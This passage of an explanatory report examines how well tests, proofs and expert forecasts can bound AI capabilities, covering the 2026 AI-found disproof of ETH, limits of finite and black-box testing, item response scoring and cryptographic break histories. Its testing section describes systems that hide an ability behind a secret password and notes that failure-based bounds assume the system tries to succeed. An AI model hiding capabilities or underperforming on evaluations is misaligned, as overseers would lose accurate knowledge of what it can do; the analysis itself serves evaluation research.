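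**Choosing a different problem.** An agent can often avoid a hard problem by solving a different one. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern lists ways the US National Security Agency obtained secrets without solving the mathematical problem behind a code, such as intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them. This is the most damaging objection to Adams's barriers, because the designers would also have to close every route around the hard problem.

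Gwern also argues that specialised chips and far larger machines can overcome steep growth in the computation a task requires. They help a great deal when that growth is polynomial, but very little when it is exponential.

**Small advantages.** In a contest, an agent needs only to do better than its opponents. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo's 2016 rating with champion Magnus Carlsen's highest rating. The gap implies that Komodo would score about 94% per game, and its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8%. Advantages can accumulate the same way in trading or research, but not when every attempt fails completely and teaches the agent nothing, as in guessing a random key.

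Naam had also applied the hardness argument to machines that design other machines. If the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as its designers could build one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as them, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern answers that the machine could easily copy itself, and the copy would be just as intelligent. Naam also assumes a fixed amount of computation, although a successful machine could get more.

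If P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and under stronger assumptions people can build problems that resist direct attack. These limits do not imply that AI will stay close to human ability, because they apply to people too. Programs that beat every human at chess and Go show that people can be far below the limits. The conjecture that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time is stronger, and P ≠ NP would not settle it.

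### The disproof of ETH

Models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached nearly identical disproofs of ETH on 16 October 2026, according to Geekweek, and the companies announced them on 26 October. For those ten days, ETH, which hundreds of papers relied on, was known to be false, but few people outside the companies could have found out. Anyone who estimated the limits of algorithms from the published literature during that time would have used a false assumption. The fact that two models found the disproof on the same day also suggests that other models of similar ability could have found it, even without an announcement.

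UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's algorithm as deterministic, meaning that it makes no random choices. The algorithm counts exactly how many settings of the variables satisfy a formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum length, and its memory use grows only polynomially. Counting the solutions also settles whether any exist, but it is usually harder. When each clause has at most two variables, for example, a program can quickly decide whether a solution exists, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all.

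Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both companies' algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)),

where O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below εn for every fixed ε, which is exactly what ETH forbids. Because the method works for every fixed clause length, it refutes strong ETH as well. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes, but the weaker bound still disproves ETH.

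The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Geekweek reports that the new method overtakes naive search only at about 10 million variables, where both would need about 2^10,000,000 steps, so no computer could finish either. The older 3-SAT methods are much harder to beat than naive search. As a rough estimate, assuming the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new method's exponent is about 0.84n for a trillion variables and 0.46n for 10^100 variables. A method with 1.307^n steps has an exponent of about 0.39n, so the new method would overtake it only at around 10^168 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The true constant would change the crossover point, but the method is clearly a galactic algorithm.

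The result also leaves P versus NP open. A polynomial such as n^10 equals 2^(10 log₂ n), so its exponent grows only logarithmically with n. For a trillion variables, n^10 is about 2^399, while the new algorithm's bound, under the same rough assumptions, is about 2^(840 billion).

Brunner and colleagues measure the remaining distance with the *power index*, the lowest value α can approach when a method takes 2^(L^α) steps on inputs of length L. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the index of SAT is exactly 1. The October algorithms are consistent with this because they do not save a fixed power of n. Even an index of 0 would not prove P = NP, since a method that takes 2^((log L)^2) steps has index 0, but its step count grows faster than any polynomial.

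### What happened to the limits built on ETH

Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Geekweek. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara thought about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look. Most of the limits in such papers still hold in a slightly weaker form if the older Satisfiability Hypothesis is true.

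Researchers usually derive these limits by *reduction*, which means translating 3-SAT into the problem they want to study. If a quick translation turns a formula of size s into a problem of size about s^b, a very fast method for the new problem would also solve 3-SAT faster than the conjecture allows. Brunner and colleagues prove that, under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no method solves the new problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps on inputs of size N. For the shortest round trip through N points on a flat map, b is 2. ETH had ruled out methods whose exponent grows more slowly than √N, and its replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, rules out exponents such as N^0.49. At 10,000 points, ignoring constants, √N is 100 and N^0.49 is about 91.

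Some limits weakened much more. Suppose a network has k rows of k points, and the task is to choose one point from each row so that every two chosen points are joined. Trying every choice takes k^k steps. ETH implied that no method could do much better, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis allows one that takes about 2^k steps. With k = 1,000, that is about 10^301 steps instead of 10^3000. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that nobody knows how to get such a method from the new algorithms. Stefan Szeider has proposed keeping the old limit for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

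The new algorithms also help with some other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that one of these is finding the fewest points in a network that touch every link. But if a task requires the chosen points to form a connected network, the obvious translation into logic needs about n log n variables. The exponent in the new running time then grows faster than n, so the translation gives no subexponential method.

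The disproof has also led to more limits on circuits. Ryan Williams of MIT had already shown that beating exhaustive search on suitable problems implies that certain circuits must be large. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) derives such limits from the ability to count solutions in subexponential time.

### How much expert belief was worth

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed ETH, found the disproof surprising. The Standard quotes Paturi as saying the research built around ETH "would not simply disappear". Impagliazzo would have preferred that a person had found the disproof and could explain the thinking behind it. He said the result does not threaten security, although later extensions might require stronger encryption. Williams had publicly doubted ETH and felt vindicated.

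Williams had explained similar doubts about strong ETH in an interview that Mediafax reproduces. Other NP-complete problems, such as finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, already had methods faster than 2^n, and Williams saw no good reason why SAT should be different. Williams's own attempts to refute strong ETH failed badly, but the ideas in them solved other problems. Williams said people liked the hypothesis because it implied that many textbook algorithms are the best possible, which makes for "a convenient worldview". Convenience is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true. Decades of failed attempts to refute it are better evidence, but they mainly show that the ideas people had tried did not work.

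Williams says Impagliazzo always stressed that strong ETH was a hypothesis, meant to make people think, and deliberately did not call it a conjecture. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, researchers had nevertheless long treated ETH itself as almost settled. Claimed proofs also need care. In 2025 a journal article claimed to prove that SAT requires close to exhaustive search, and therefore that P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible SAT algorithms.

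The disproof of ETH is a reason to be somewhat less confident in P ≠ NP, because expert opinion supported both. Twyman, in *Another AI Breakthrough*, relays a chatbot's summary in which Williams makes this point, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still thinks P ≠ NP is probably true. The change in confidence should be modest, because ETH made a far stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and the new algorithm is only slightly faster than ETH allowed and still far from polynomial time.

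### Unique Games and linear programming

In October OpenAI also released a proof of the *Unique Games Conjecture*, with a Lean version, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In a unique game, a player colours the points of a network using k colours. Each link has a rule that, for every colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find. The player picks a colour for one point, follows the rules outwards, and tries another starting colour if they clash. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the task becomes NP-hard when a few rules must fail. With enough colours, for example, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold together from games in which at most 1% can.

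Suppose a program must divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method published by Michel Goemans and David Williamson in 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing even 88% would be NP-hard if Khot's conjecture was true. That result no longer depends on the conjecture, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can guarantee 88%. If P = NP, a program could find the best division exactly in polynomial time.

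The proof weakens Gwern's point about approximation, but only for guarantees that cover every input. A solver may still get 99% of the best result on the networks that people actually have. Even an NP-hard guarantee may take fewer than 2^n steps. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer showed in 2010 how to find good solutions to unique games in about 2^(n^c) steps, where c approaches zero as the share of rules that can hold together approaches 100%. For 3-SAT, Brunner and colleagues give a limit that applies even to algorithms given much more than polynomial time. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps are not enough to reliably distinguish satisfiable formulas with m clauses from those in which some fixed share of the clauses must fail.

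On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is a *strongly polynomial* algorithm for linear programming. Polynomial-time methods have existed since 1979, but their number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the input. The new method's step count is polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints alone. This improves what a solver can provably achieve, whether or not P = NP. The method may not be faster than existing software on ordinary planning problems, because a polynomial bound can still have a large exponent or constant factor.

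The other result disproves the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, and Lean has checked the proof. The constraints of a linear program enclose a region with flat faces, and if a best plan exists, there is one at a corner. The *simplex method*, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The conjecture held that a route of polynomial length always connects any two corners. In the new counterexamples, the shortest route between some corners is longer than any polynomial bound. Whichever corner a simplex program starts from, some goal puts the best plan too far away to reach in polynomially many moves, whatever rule the program uses to choose edges.

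This puts a tighter limit on methods that follow edges, again regardless of P versus NP, but not on linear programming as a whole. The strongly polynomial algorithm solves the same problems, so it must do more than follow edges. If a system solved large cases of this kind in a polynomial number of steps, an observer could conclude that it was using something other than the simplex method.

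## What a finite set of test questions can certify

If no proof or trusted conjecture limits the methods a system could use, a tester can judge it only by its answers. Suppose a program has added a million pairs of numbers correctly. It may add every pair correctly, or it may return 0 whenever the first number is 7,203,118,446, which the tester never tried. For each untested pair, we can write a program that gives a wrong answer only on that pair, so infinitely many programs agree on any finite set of test questions and differ elsewhere.

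Edward Moore proved a version of this in 1956 for machines with a finite number of internal states. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that the behaviour a tester has seen may be the machine's complete rule or only part of a larger machine's rule. A box that has acted like a light switch for 1,000 presses may contain a counter that changes its behaviour on the next press. Observations can therefore put a lower bound on the number of states, but never an upper bound. Even knowing the number of states may not help much. A lock with 40 states and two buttons might open only after one particular sequence of 39 presses, and there are about 550 billion such sequences.

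Reading the program's code does not solve the problem in general. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, given any program A and an input for it, we can write a new program that runs A on that input, ignores the result, and then adds two numbers. The new program adds correctly if A stops, and never produces an answer if A runs forever. A procedure that could determine whether any program adds correctly could therefore also determine whether any program stops on a given input, which Alan Turing had already proved impossible.

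Capability claims usually concern running time as well, since a program that takes a trillion years to factor a number is not a practical threat. Rice's theorem does not cover running time, because two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) extends the argument and proves that no procedure can decide whether a program runs in polynomial time. No procedure can even confirm every program that does without also confirming some that do not.

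These theorems rule out a procedure that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones written to make a proof easy. The theorems also assume that programs may run forever and accept inputs of any length. If an AI model accepts inputs of at most 1,000 bits and always stops, a tester could in principle run it on every input, but there are about 10^301 of them, too many to test in practice.

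### Averages over known sources of questions

Testers can still certify narrower claims. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) define a capability as a statement about a whole family of tasks, and ask when testing some of those tasks is enough to certify it. In their setting, the tester can query the system but cannot inspect its internals, and the system does not change during testing.

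In the first setting, the claim concerns average performance on random questions from known sources. With a single source, a standard calculation shows that 738 independent questions are enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This number is the same whatever method the system uses, whether a lookup table or an undiscovered algorithm.

A system may have to answer questions from m different sources, such as hospitals, courts and schools. Wu and colleagues prove that if the sources have nothing in common, the tester needs on the order of m/ε² questions to estimate every source's error rate to within ε. In their proof, the system's error rate on each source is slightly above or slightly below one half, as if decided by an independent coin toss. Results from one source then give no information about another, so the tester has to sample them all. Finding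 only the worst error rate also takes on the order of m/ε² questions, because any source could be the worst.

Overlap between the sources makes the test cheaper. The tester can draw all the questions from one mixed pool and reweight the answers. If a question is twice as common in hospitals as in the pool, its answer counts double towards the hospital estimate. Uneven weights increase the random error, and Wu and colleagues measure this with the *χ²-radius*, V. For each source, they take the average over the pool of (weight − 1)². V is the largest of these averages when the tester has chosen the pool to make that largest value as small as possible. The number of questions needed is then at most a constant times

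(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the allowed chance that any estimate is off by more than ε. A hundred sources with no questions in common have V = 99. If each source instead draws evenly from its own half of a shared pool, every weight is 0 or 2 and V is at most 1, so the bound is fifty times smaller.

Wu and colleagues also show that this is close to the best possible. The dependence on V is unavoidable except when some source puts much more weight on very rare questions than the test does, a case they leave open. The logarithm of m is necessary even when V is small. If the family of sources is infinite, the tester can use a finite list that contains a source close to each member of the family.

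The guarantee fails for questions that the pool leaves out. If 10% of the questions in real use are of a kind missing from the pool, the true error rate can differ from the estimate by up to 10 percentage points, even after a billion tests. The guarantee also fails if the system changes its method after the test, because the theorem assumes a fixed system.

Random sampling also requires fresh questions. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies what a tester can learn when the system may have trained on the test questions. If the tester sees only the answers to those questions, an accurate estimate is possible only when a small number of cases make up most of real use. Reading English aloud is one such task. In a collection of 4.2 billion word occurrences from Reddit, 10,000 words account for nearly 93%, so a tester can check a reading program on those words even if it has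 seen them before. Most mathematics problems worth setting do not repeat this often.

Talwar shows that further queries can expose an error without an answer key when the right answers follow a suitable rule. Suppose the task is to multiply x by a fixed number, in arithmetic that wraps round to zero at some maximum. The tester picks a random r, asks the system for the answers at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second from the first. Each input is random, so if the system is right on nearly all inputs, the difference is probably the correct answer for x. The tester can then check the system's direct answer for x against it.

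### Rules that must hold everywhere

Averages are not enough for claims such as "this program always adds correctly" or "this system cannot break this code on any input". In their second setting, Wu and colleagues consider systems that take n bits of input, and ask a tester to estimate the number of inputs on which a system fails. Suppose the tester may make T queries and the estimate may be off by at most M. They prove that if n is large enough and

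T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

no testing strategy succeeds with a probability of at least two thirds on every system, even if the tester knows that the system is a small circuit.

The proof compares a perfect system with one that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position. With at most T queries, the tester misses the block at least three quarters of the time. When that happens, both systems give the same answers, and no single estimate of the number of failures is within M of both 0 and 2M + 1. The faulty system is hardly more complicated than the perfect one, because it needs only two extra comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block.

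For a program that adds two 32-bit numbers, n is 64. A tester who makes a billion queries cannot reliably distinguish a perfect adder from one that fails on 4.6 billion pairs. Those pairs are about one in four billion of all possible inputs, so ordinary users would hardly ever enter one, but they would matter a great deal to someone who could choose the inputs.

The same argument applies to capability ceilings, with success and failure swapped. A system that fails every question in a test may succeed on a block of questions the tester never reached. A developer could deliberately build such a system by making an ability available only after someone enters a secret 64-bit password. A billion different guesses would have about a one in 18 billion chance of finding the password. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives limits from systems that respond to a hidden condition,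 but cautions that its results do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

Wu and colleagues give one exception. A *parity function* picks out certain bits of the input and reports whether an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. The test is this powerful because the tester knows beforehand that the system computes some parity function, so its answers on tested inputs constrain its answers on untested ones. Someone testing an unknown algorithm has no such knowledge.

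### When the system solves every question

Test designers often use *item response models*, which estimate a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question, or item, on the same scale. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted a standard version to the results of 102 language models. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

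where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's *discrimination*, which controls how quickly the chance rises with ability. A system whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose a system solves ten items of difficulty 3, each with a = 1. If the answers are independent at any given ability, the chance of solving all ten is P^10.

| Ability θ | Chance of solving one item | Chance of solving all ten |
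|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.993 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The last column is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed result for each possible ability. It keeps rising towards 1 as ability increases, so the result sets no upper bound on ability. The result does set a lower bound, since an ability below about 4.05 would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

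More items of the same difficulty help little. If the system solved a thousand of them, the floor would rise only to about 8.8, and there would still be no ceiling. Hofmann and colleagues measure how much an item helps to estimate an ability by a²P(1 − P). For these items it is 0.25 at ability 3 but less than 0.007 at ability 8. Their method therefore gives harder items to stronger models. Using fifty times fewer items, it gave steadier and more predictive scores than random selection did on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

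A single failure would provide an upper limit. If the system also failed an eleventh item, of difficulty 7, the likelihood would peak at an ability of about 6.3, and any ability above 9.9 would make that failure less than 5% likely. This limit comes entirely from the failed item, so it holds only for the method and tools the system used on that item.

Reports often give a finite ability estimate even after a perfect score, and that number depends on an added assumption. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), for example, combines the answers with a *prior*, a distribution of abilities assumed before the test. Its prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives an ability of about 3.6 for the ten solved items. With a standard deviation of 3, the same answers would give about 5.7.

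Other conventions can be worse. *Estimation of Person Ability under Rapid and Effortful Responding* describes one that caps the estimate at the logarithm of twice the number of items. This gives 3.0 for our system, but with that ability it would have had only a one in a thousand chance of solving all ten items. The problem also occurs in tests of people. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) compared three ways of estimating ability from answers to the LSAT, the American law school admission test. For the 30% of candidates with perfect scores, the estimates differed by a third of the whole scale.

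The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, as *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 8 means nothing on its own. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) note that the fitted numbers also depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks the researchers included.

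Zhou and colleagues instead rate the demands of each question on 18 fixed scales, using written descriptions of the levels. For example, a question about where someone with a false belief will look for a marble may be level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. The scales have no upper end, which is an improvement, but the descriptions put everything from level 5 upwards into one category, "5+". If a system solved every available question, we would again have only a lower bound on its ability.

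### When the system fails every attempt

Suppose a system makes 300 independent attempts to break into a computer and fails every time. If its chance of success per attempt were 1%, it would fail 300 times in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance of success per attempt is at most about 1%. In general, if all n attempts fail, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

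This limit may be too weak for the decision at hand. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and would almost certainly succeed within 1,000. The tester would need about three million failures to lower the limit to one in a million.

The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten tries at each of 30 randomly chosen targets, and the system always gets the same result on the same target. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the limit on the chance of success against a new target is about 9.5%. If all 300 attempts were at the same target, the tester would learn almost nothing about other targets.

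Even with independent attempts, the 1% limit applies only to the same method under the same conditions. For example, repeating the test with GPT-4 Turbo's original tools, however many times, would not have predicted its much higher success rate on buffer overflows with a better scaffold. Repetition reduces the uncertainty due to luck, but not the uncertainty about untried methods. Every such limit also assumes that the system is trying to succeed.

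### Estimating the cost from information

An evaluator might avoid these problems by working out what a task must cost before any system attempts it. Lutati (2025), in *The Agent Capability Problem*, treats problem-solving as a search for information and estimates the cost as

(total information needed / information gained per step) × cost per step.

If the result exceeds the system's budget, the evaluator predicts failure. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

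Suppose one of 1,024 boxes contains a prize and each step costs $1. Finding the prize takes 10 bits of information. A system that can check whether the prize is in a chosen half of the remaining boxes gains one bit per step, so its estimated cost is $10. A system that opens boxes one at a time gains about 0.011 bits from the first box, so its estimated cost is about $895. An evaluator who knew only the second method would conclude that a $100 budget was far too small, although the first method needs only $10.

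The information gained per step therefore depends on the method. To get a ceiling from the formula, the evaluator would need to know the most information any step could give. We know this maximum for comparison sorting, where each comparison gives at most one bit, but nobody knows a useful maximum for most tasks.

Lutati proves that the estimate never exceeds the average number of steps if the expected gain per step never rises. Opening boxes one at a time breaks this assumption, because each box reveals more as fewer remain. Finding the prize takes about 512 steps on average, but the estimate is 895. The total is also defined inconsistently. Lutati's formal definition uses the uncertainty about a yes-or-no fact, which never exceeds one bit, while the estimation procedure uses the uncertainty about which candidate is correct, as in the box example.

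Factoring a number requires no information beyond the number itself, because the number completely determines its prime factors. The missing information in Shannon's sense is therefore zero bits, and the only difficulty is computation. If an evaluator enters a figure above zero, it describes how little a particular reasoner can work out, which again depends on the method.

Lutati tested the framework on two small tasks. In one, a language model had to find the slope of a line from noisy measurements. In the other, programs coloured networks of 8 to 15 points with three colours so that no linked points matched. In all 750 networks, the programs took at least as many steps as predicted. But in all five settings Lutati lists, the prediction equals the number of points, which is the obvious minimum for a program that colours one point at a time. For one group of 15-point networks, the prediction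 was 15 steps, while Lutati's own search averaged 18.3 and a random search averaged 47.4. These results do not show that the formula can predict how much work a hard problem takes or the effect of a new method.

### Contests between systems

Testers who run out of hard questions can make systems compete against each other. The Elo system, which chess players use, gives each player a rating R and predicts A's average score against B, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, as

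1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

The Elo rating system is an item response model with the opponent's rating in place of the item's difficulty. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. A contest has no fixed maximum score, so it can still distinguish between systems that have all solved every question on an ordinary test.

But the formula uses only the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction, and if every system became ten times faster at the same moment, the ratings might not change. A rating therefore does not show how large a number a system can factor. When one system wins every game, the data again set no upper limit on its lead, because the likelihood keeps rising with its rating.

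An evaluator can give the ratings some absolute meaning by entering a program whose method and hardware are known. A system that beats this program is at least as good at the contest, which gives another lower bound. The rules also affect what a win shows. If the players set problems for each other, one can multiply two large primes and ask the other for the factors. The opponent's failure would not show that the winner can factor numbers of that size, because the winner already knew the answer.

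## How well experts predicted the difficulty of breaking codes

Code designers must choose a key size without a test that rules out every unknown attack, so they estimate how much work the best published attack would need and add a margin. Cryptographers have made such estimates since the 1970s, and later attacks have shown how accurate many of them were. These estimates are the longest record of attempts to bound capabilities using known methods.

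### Bits of security

A code has b *bits of security* if the best known attack on it needs about 2^b operations, so each extra bit doubles the number of operations. A cipher with a 128-bit key has at most about 128 bits of security, because an attacker can always try all 2^128 keys.

The figure also depends on what counts as an operation. According to Bernstein's *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) estimates that a key search on AES-128, the 128-bit version of the most widely used cipher, takes 2^143 logic-gate operations. That is about 33,000 operations per key. NIST made this total the minimum needed to break new codes meant to resist quantum computers.

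Researchers rate a code's strength in bits by the best known attack, so the rating depends on published research. If someone publishes an attack that needs a thousandth of the computation, the code loses ten bits. The published rating is too high if the discoverer keeps that attack secret. On 2 December 2026 US agencies acknowledged that unpublished discoveries by AI companies affect codes now in use, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

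Experts can also disagree about how much work a known attack takes. The designers of Kyber-512 estimated that breaking it would take 2^151 gate operations, but said the true number could be up to 2^16 times higher or lower, so it could fall below NIST's minimum of 2^143. Bernstein, who had helped design a competing scheme, notes that a simple later improvement reduced the work for the attacks they had considered by a factor of almost 2^10. On the cr.yp.to blog (2023), he also accused NIST of multiplying two amounts of work that it should have added. NIST kept Kyber-512 in its final standard as ML-KEM-512.

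### RSA-129

RSA is a system for encrypting and signing messages, and its public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who can factor the product can work out the private key. In 1977 its inventors published a message encrypted with a 129-digit product, now known as RSA-129, and challenged readers to decode it. According to Asecuritysite's *1 TB Encryption Key?* (2018), the challenge came with an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, that factoring a number of 125 or 126 digits would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best known algorithm and the fastest computers of the day.

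A team factored RSA-129 in April 1994. The mailing-list reply *Re* (1994) quotes the team's announcement that about 600 volunteers in more than 20 countries did the main computation in eight months. The computation took about 5,000 *mips-years*. *Factoring* explains that one mips-year is a year's work for a VAX 11/780, a computer that went on sale in 1977 and ran about a million instructions per second.

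With this unit, we can separate the causes of the error. If we ignore memory, the 1994 method would have taken 5,000 years on a single 1977 machine, and less on the fastest machines of that year. The difference in method therefore accounts for a factor of at least eight trillion. Faster hardware and organising volunteers account for the remaining factor of about 7,500, which reduced 5,000 years to eight months.

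New mathematics explains only a small part of the eight-trillion-fold error. The 1978 paper that introduced RSA gave a formula for an unpublished method by Richard Schroeppel, which needed about e^√(ln n × ln ln n) steps to factor a number n. For RSA-129 this comes to about 6 × 10^17 steps, or 19,000 years at a million steps per second, about two trillion times less than the forecast. Most of the error was therefore avoidable within a year of the challenge. However, Schroeppel's method was untested at that size, and mathematicians still had to find one that was this fast in practice. Carl Pomerance did so in 1981 (the date given in the University of Washington's *State of the Art in Factoring*), and the 1994 team used an improved version of his method.

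Later forecasts did better when they stated their conditions. According to the University of Washington page, factoring a 250-digit number would take 100 million times as long as factoring RSA-129 "with this method", or about 500 billion mips-years. The team that factored a 250-digit number in 2020 used a newer method, the number field sieve, and needed about 2,700 core-years (one core-year is a year's work for one processor core). At several thousand mips per core, that is roughly ten million mips-years. The forecast may have been correct about the old method, but it did not predict how much computing attackers would need.

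*The magic words are squeamish ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and Lenstra, 1995) described the RSA-129 computation. It concluded, as quoted in Shostack's *Moore's Law is a Factor in This*, that 512-bit RSA keys, which have about 155 digits, were vulnerable to any organisation with a few million dollars and a few months. In 1999 a team factored a number of that size with the number field sieve, using about 8,000 mips-years. The 1994 method would have needed roughly 500,000, about 60 times as many.

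Researchers have sometimes directly measured the gains from better algorithms and software. The team that factored the 240-digit RSA-240 in 2019 also solved a related problem, the discrete logarithm, at the same size. *RSA-240 Factored* (Schneier, 2019) reports that the main part of the discrete logarithm computation would have taken 25% less time than a smaller, 768-bit case had taken on the same older machines. The improvements in algorithms and software more than made up for the larger problem.

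Experts have also expected breaks that did not come. In 2007 a team factored a 307-digit number whose special form made it much easier to factor than an RSA key of the same length. Schneier's *307-Digit Number Factored* quotes Arjen Lenstra, who was asked whether the writing was on the wall for 1024-bit RSA and answered with "an unqualified yes". Lenstra noted that the previous step from special to ordinary numbers had taken nine years, but declined to predict the next one. Nineteen years later, nobody has announced factoring an ordinary 1024-bit key. The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that the public record is an 896-bit number, which took thousands of chips about 10 days to factor in September 2026.

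### The 35-year puzzle

In 1999, Rivest set another puzzle, LCS35, which he meant to take until 2034. The solver had to square a number about 80 trillion times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed 2,048-bit number. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the sequence. Rivest assumed 3,000 squarings per second at the start and expected chips to become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034.

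Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in April 2019, after 20 years instead of the expected 35. His ordinary desktop computer had run for only about three and a half years, averaging about 720,000 squarings per second. A separate team using specially programmed chips was about to finish after two months of computing.

Nobody had found a shortcut, so the whole error came from hardware and engineering. Rivest had expected chips to reach about 10 billion clock ticks per second by 2012, but they stayed near 4 billion. However, chips did far more arithmetic per tick than he had assumed, and programmers had written better software for large numbers. Rivest's assumptions imply about 65,000 squarings per second in 2019 if speeds rose steadily after 2012, so Fabrot's computer was about 11 times faster than forecast. This error was small compared with the one for RSA-129, mainly because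 the method did not change.

### SIKE

SIKE was a way for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. It used a problem about maps between elliptic curves that researchers had proposed for this purpose in 2011. SIKE had unusually small keys, and it survived more than four years of review in NIST's competition before advancing to the fourth round in July 2022.

A few weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. A core runs about 2^43 clock cycles in an hour. Even if each cycle counts as 4,000 gate operations, the attack took about 2^55 gate operations, nearly 90 bits below NIST's minimum.

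Hardware and engineering played almost no part in this error. Castryck and Decru used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed basing codes on the underlying problem. A search of the literature on attacks would not have found the danger, because the theorem belonged to another branch of mathematics. Larger keys would not have helped either, because the attack's running time grew so slowly with key size that breaking the largest proposed version took less than a day.

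### The attacks of 2026

HAWK is an experimental scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), an international team that included Leo Ducas designed it to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model the company had not released, found a much more efficient attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

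For HAWK-256, a small version, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) puts the new estimates for the two larger versions at 2^108 and 2^182 gate operations. Anthropic describes the result as halving the effective key size, because the designers would have to double HAWK's keys to restore the old security, though the bits of security fell by 28% to 41%, depending on the version.

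The attack still takes exponential time, and the larger versions of HAWK remain infeasible to break. Breaking HAWK-512 would take about 2^108 gate operations, or about 10 million years on a machine that performed 10^18 per second. But 2^108 is far below NIST's minimum, and doubling the size of the keys would have made the scheme much less appealing. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition, according to the security software company Keyfactor.

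AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about 8 to 10 bits. The attack is still completely impractical, because the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choice, and it does not extend to the full cipher. The cryptographer Matthew Green called the HAWK and AES results very different in quality (*Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, Cryptography Engineering blog, 2026).

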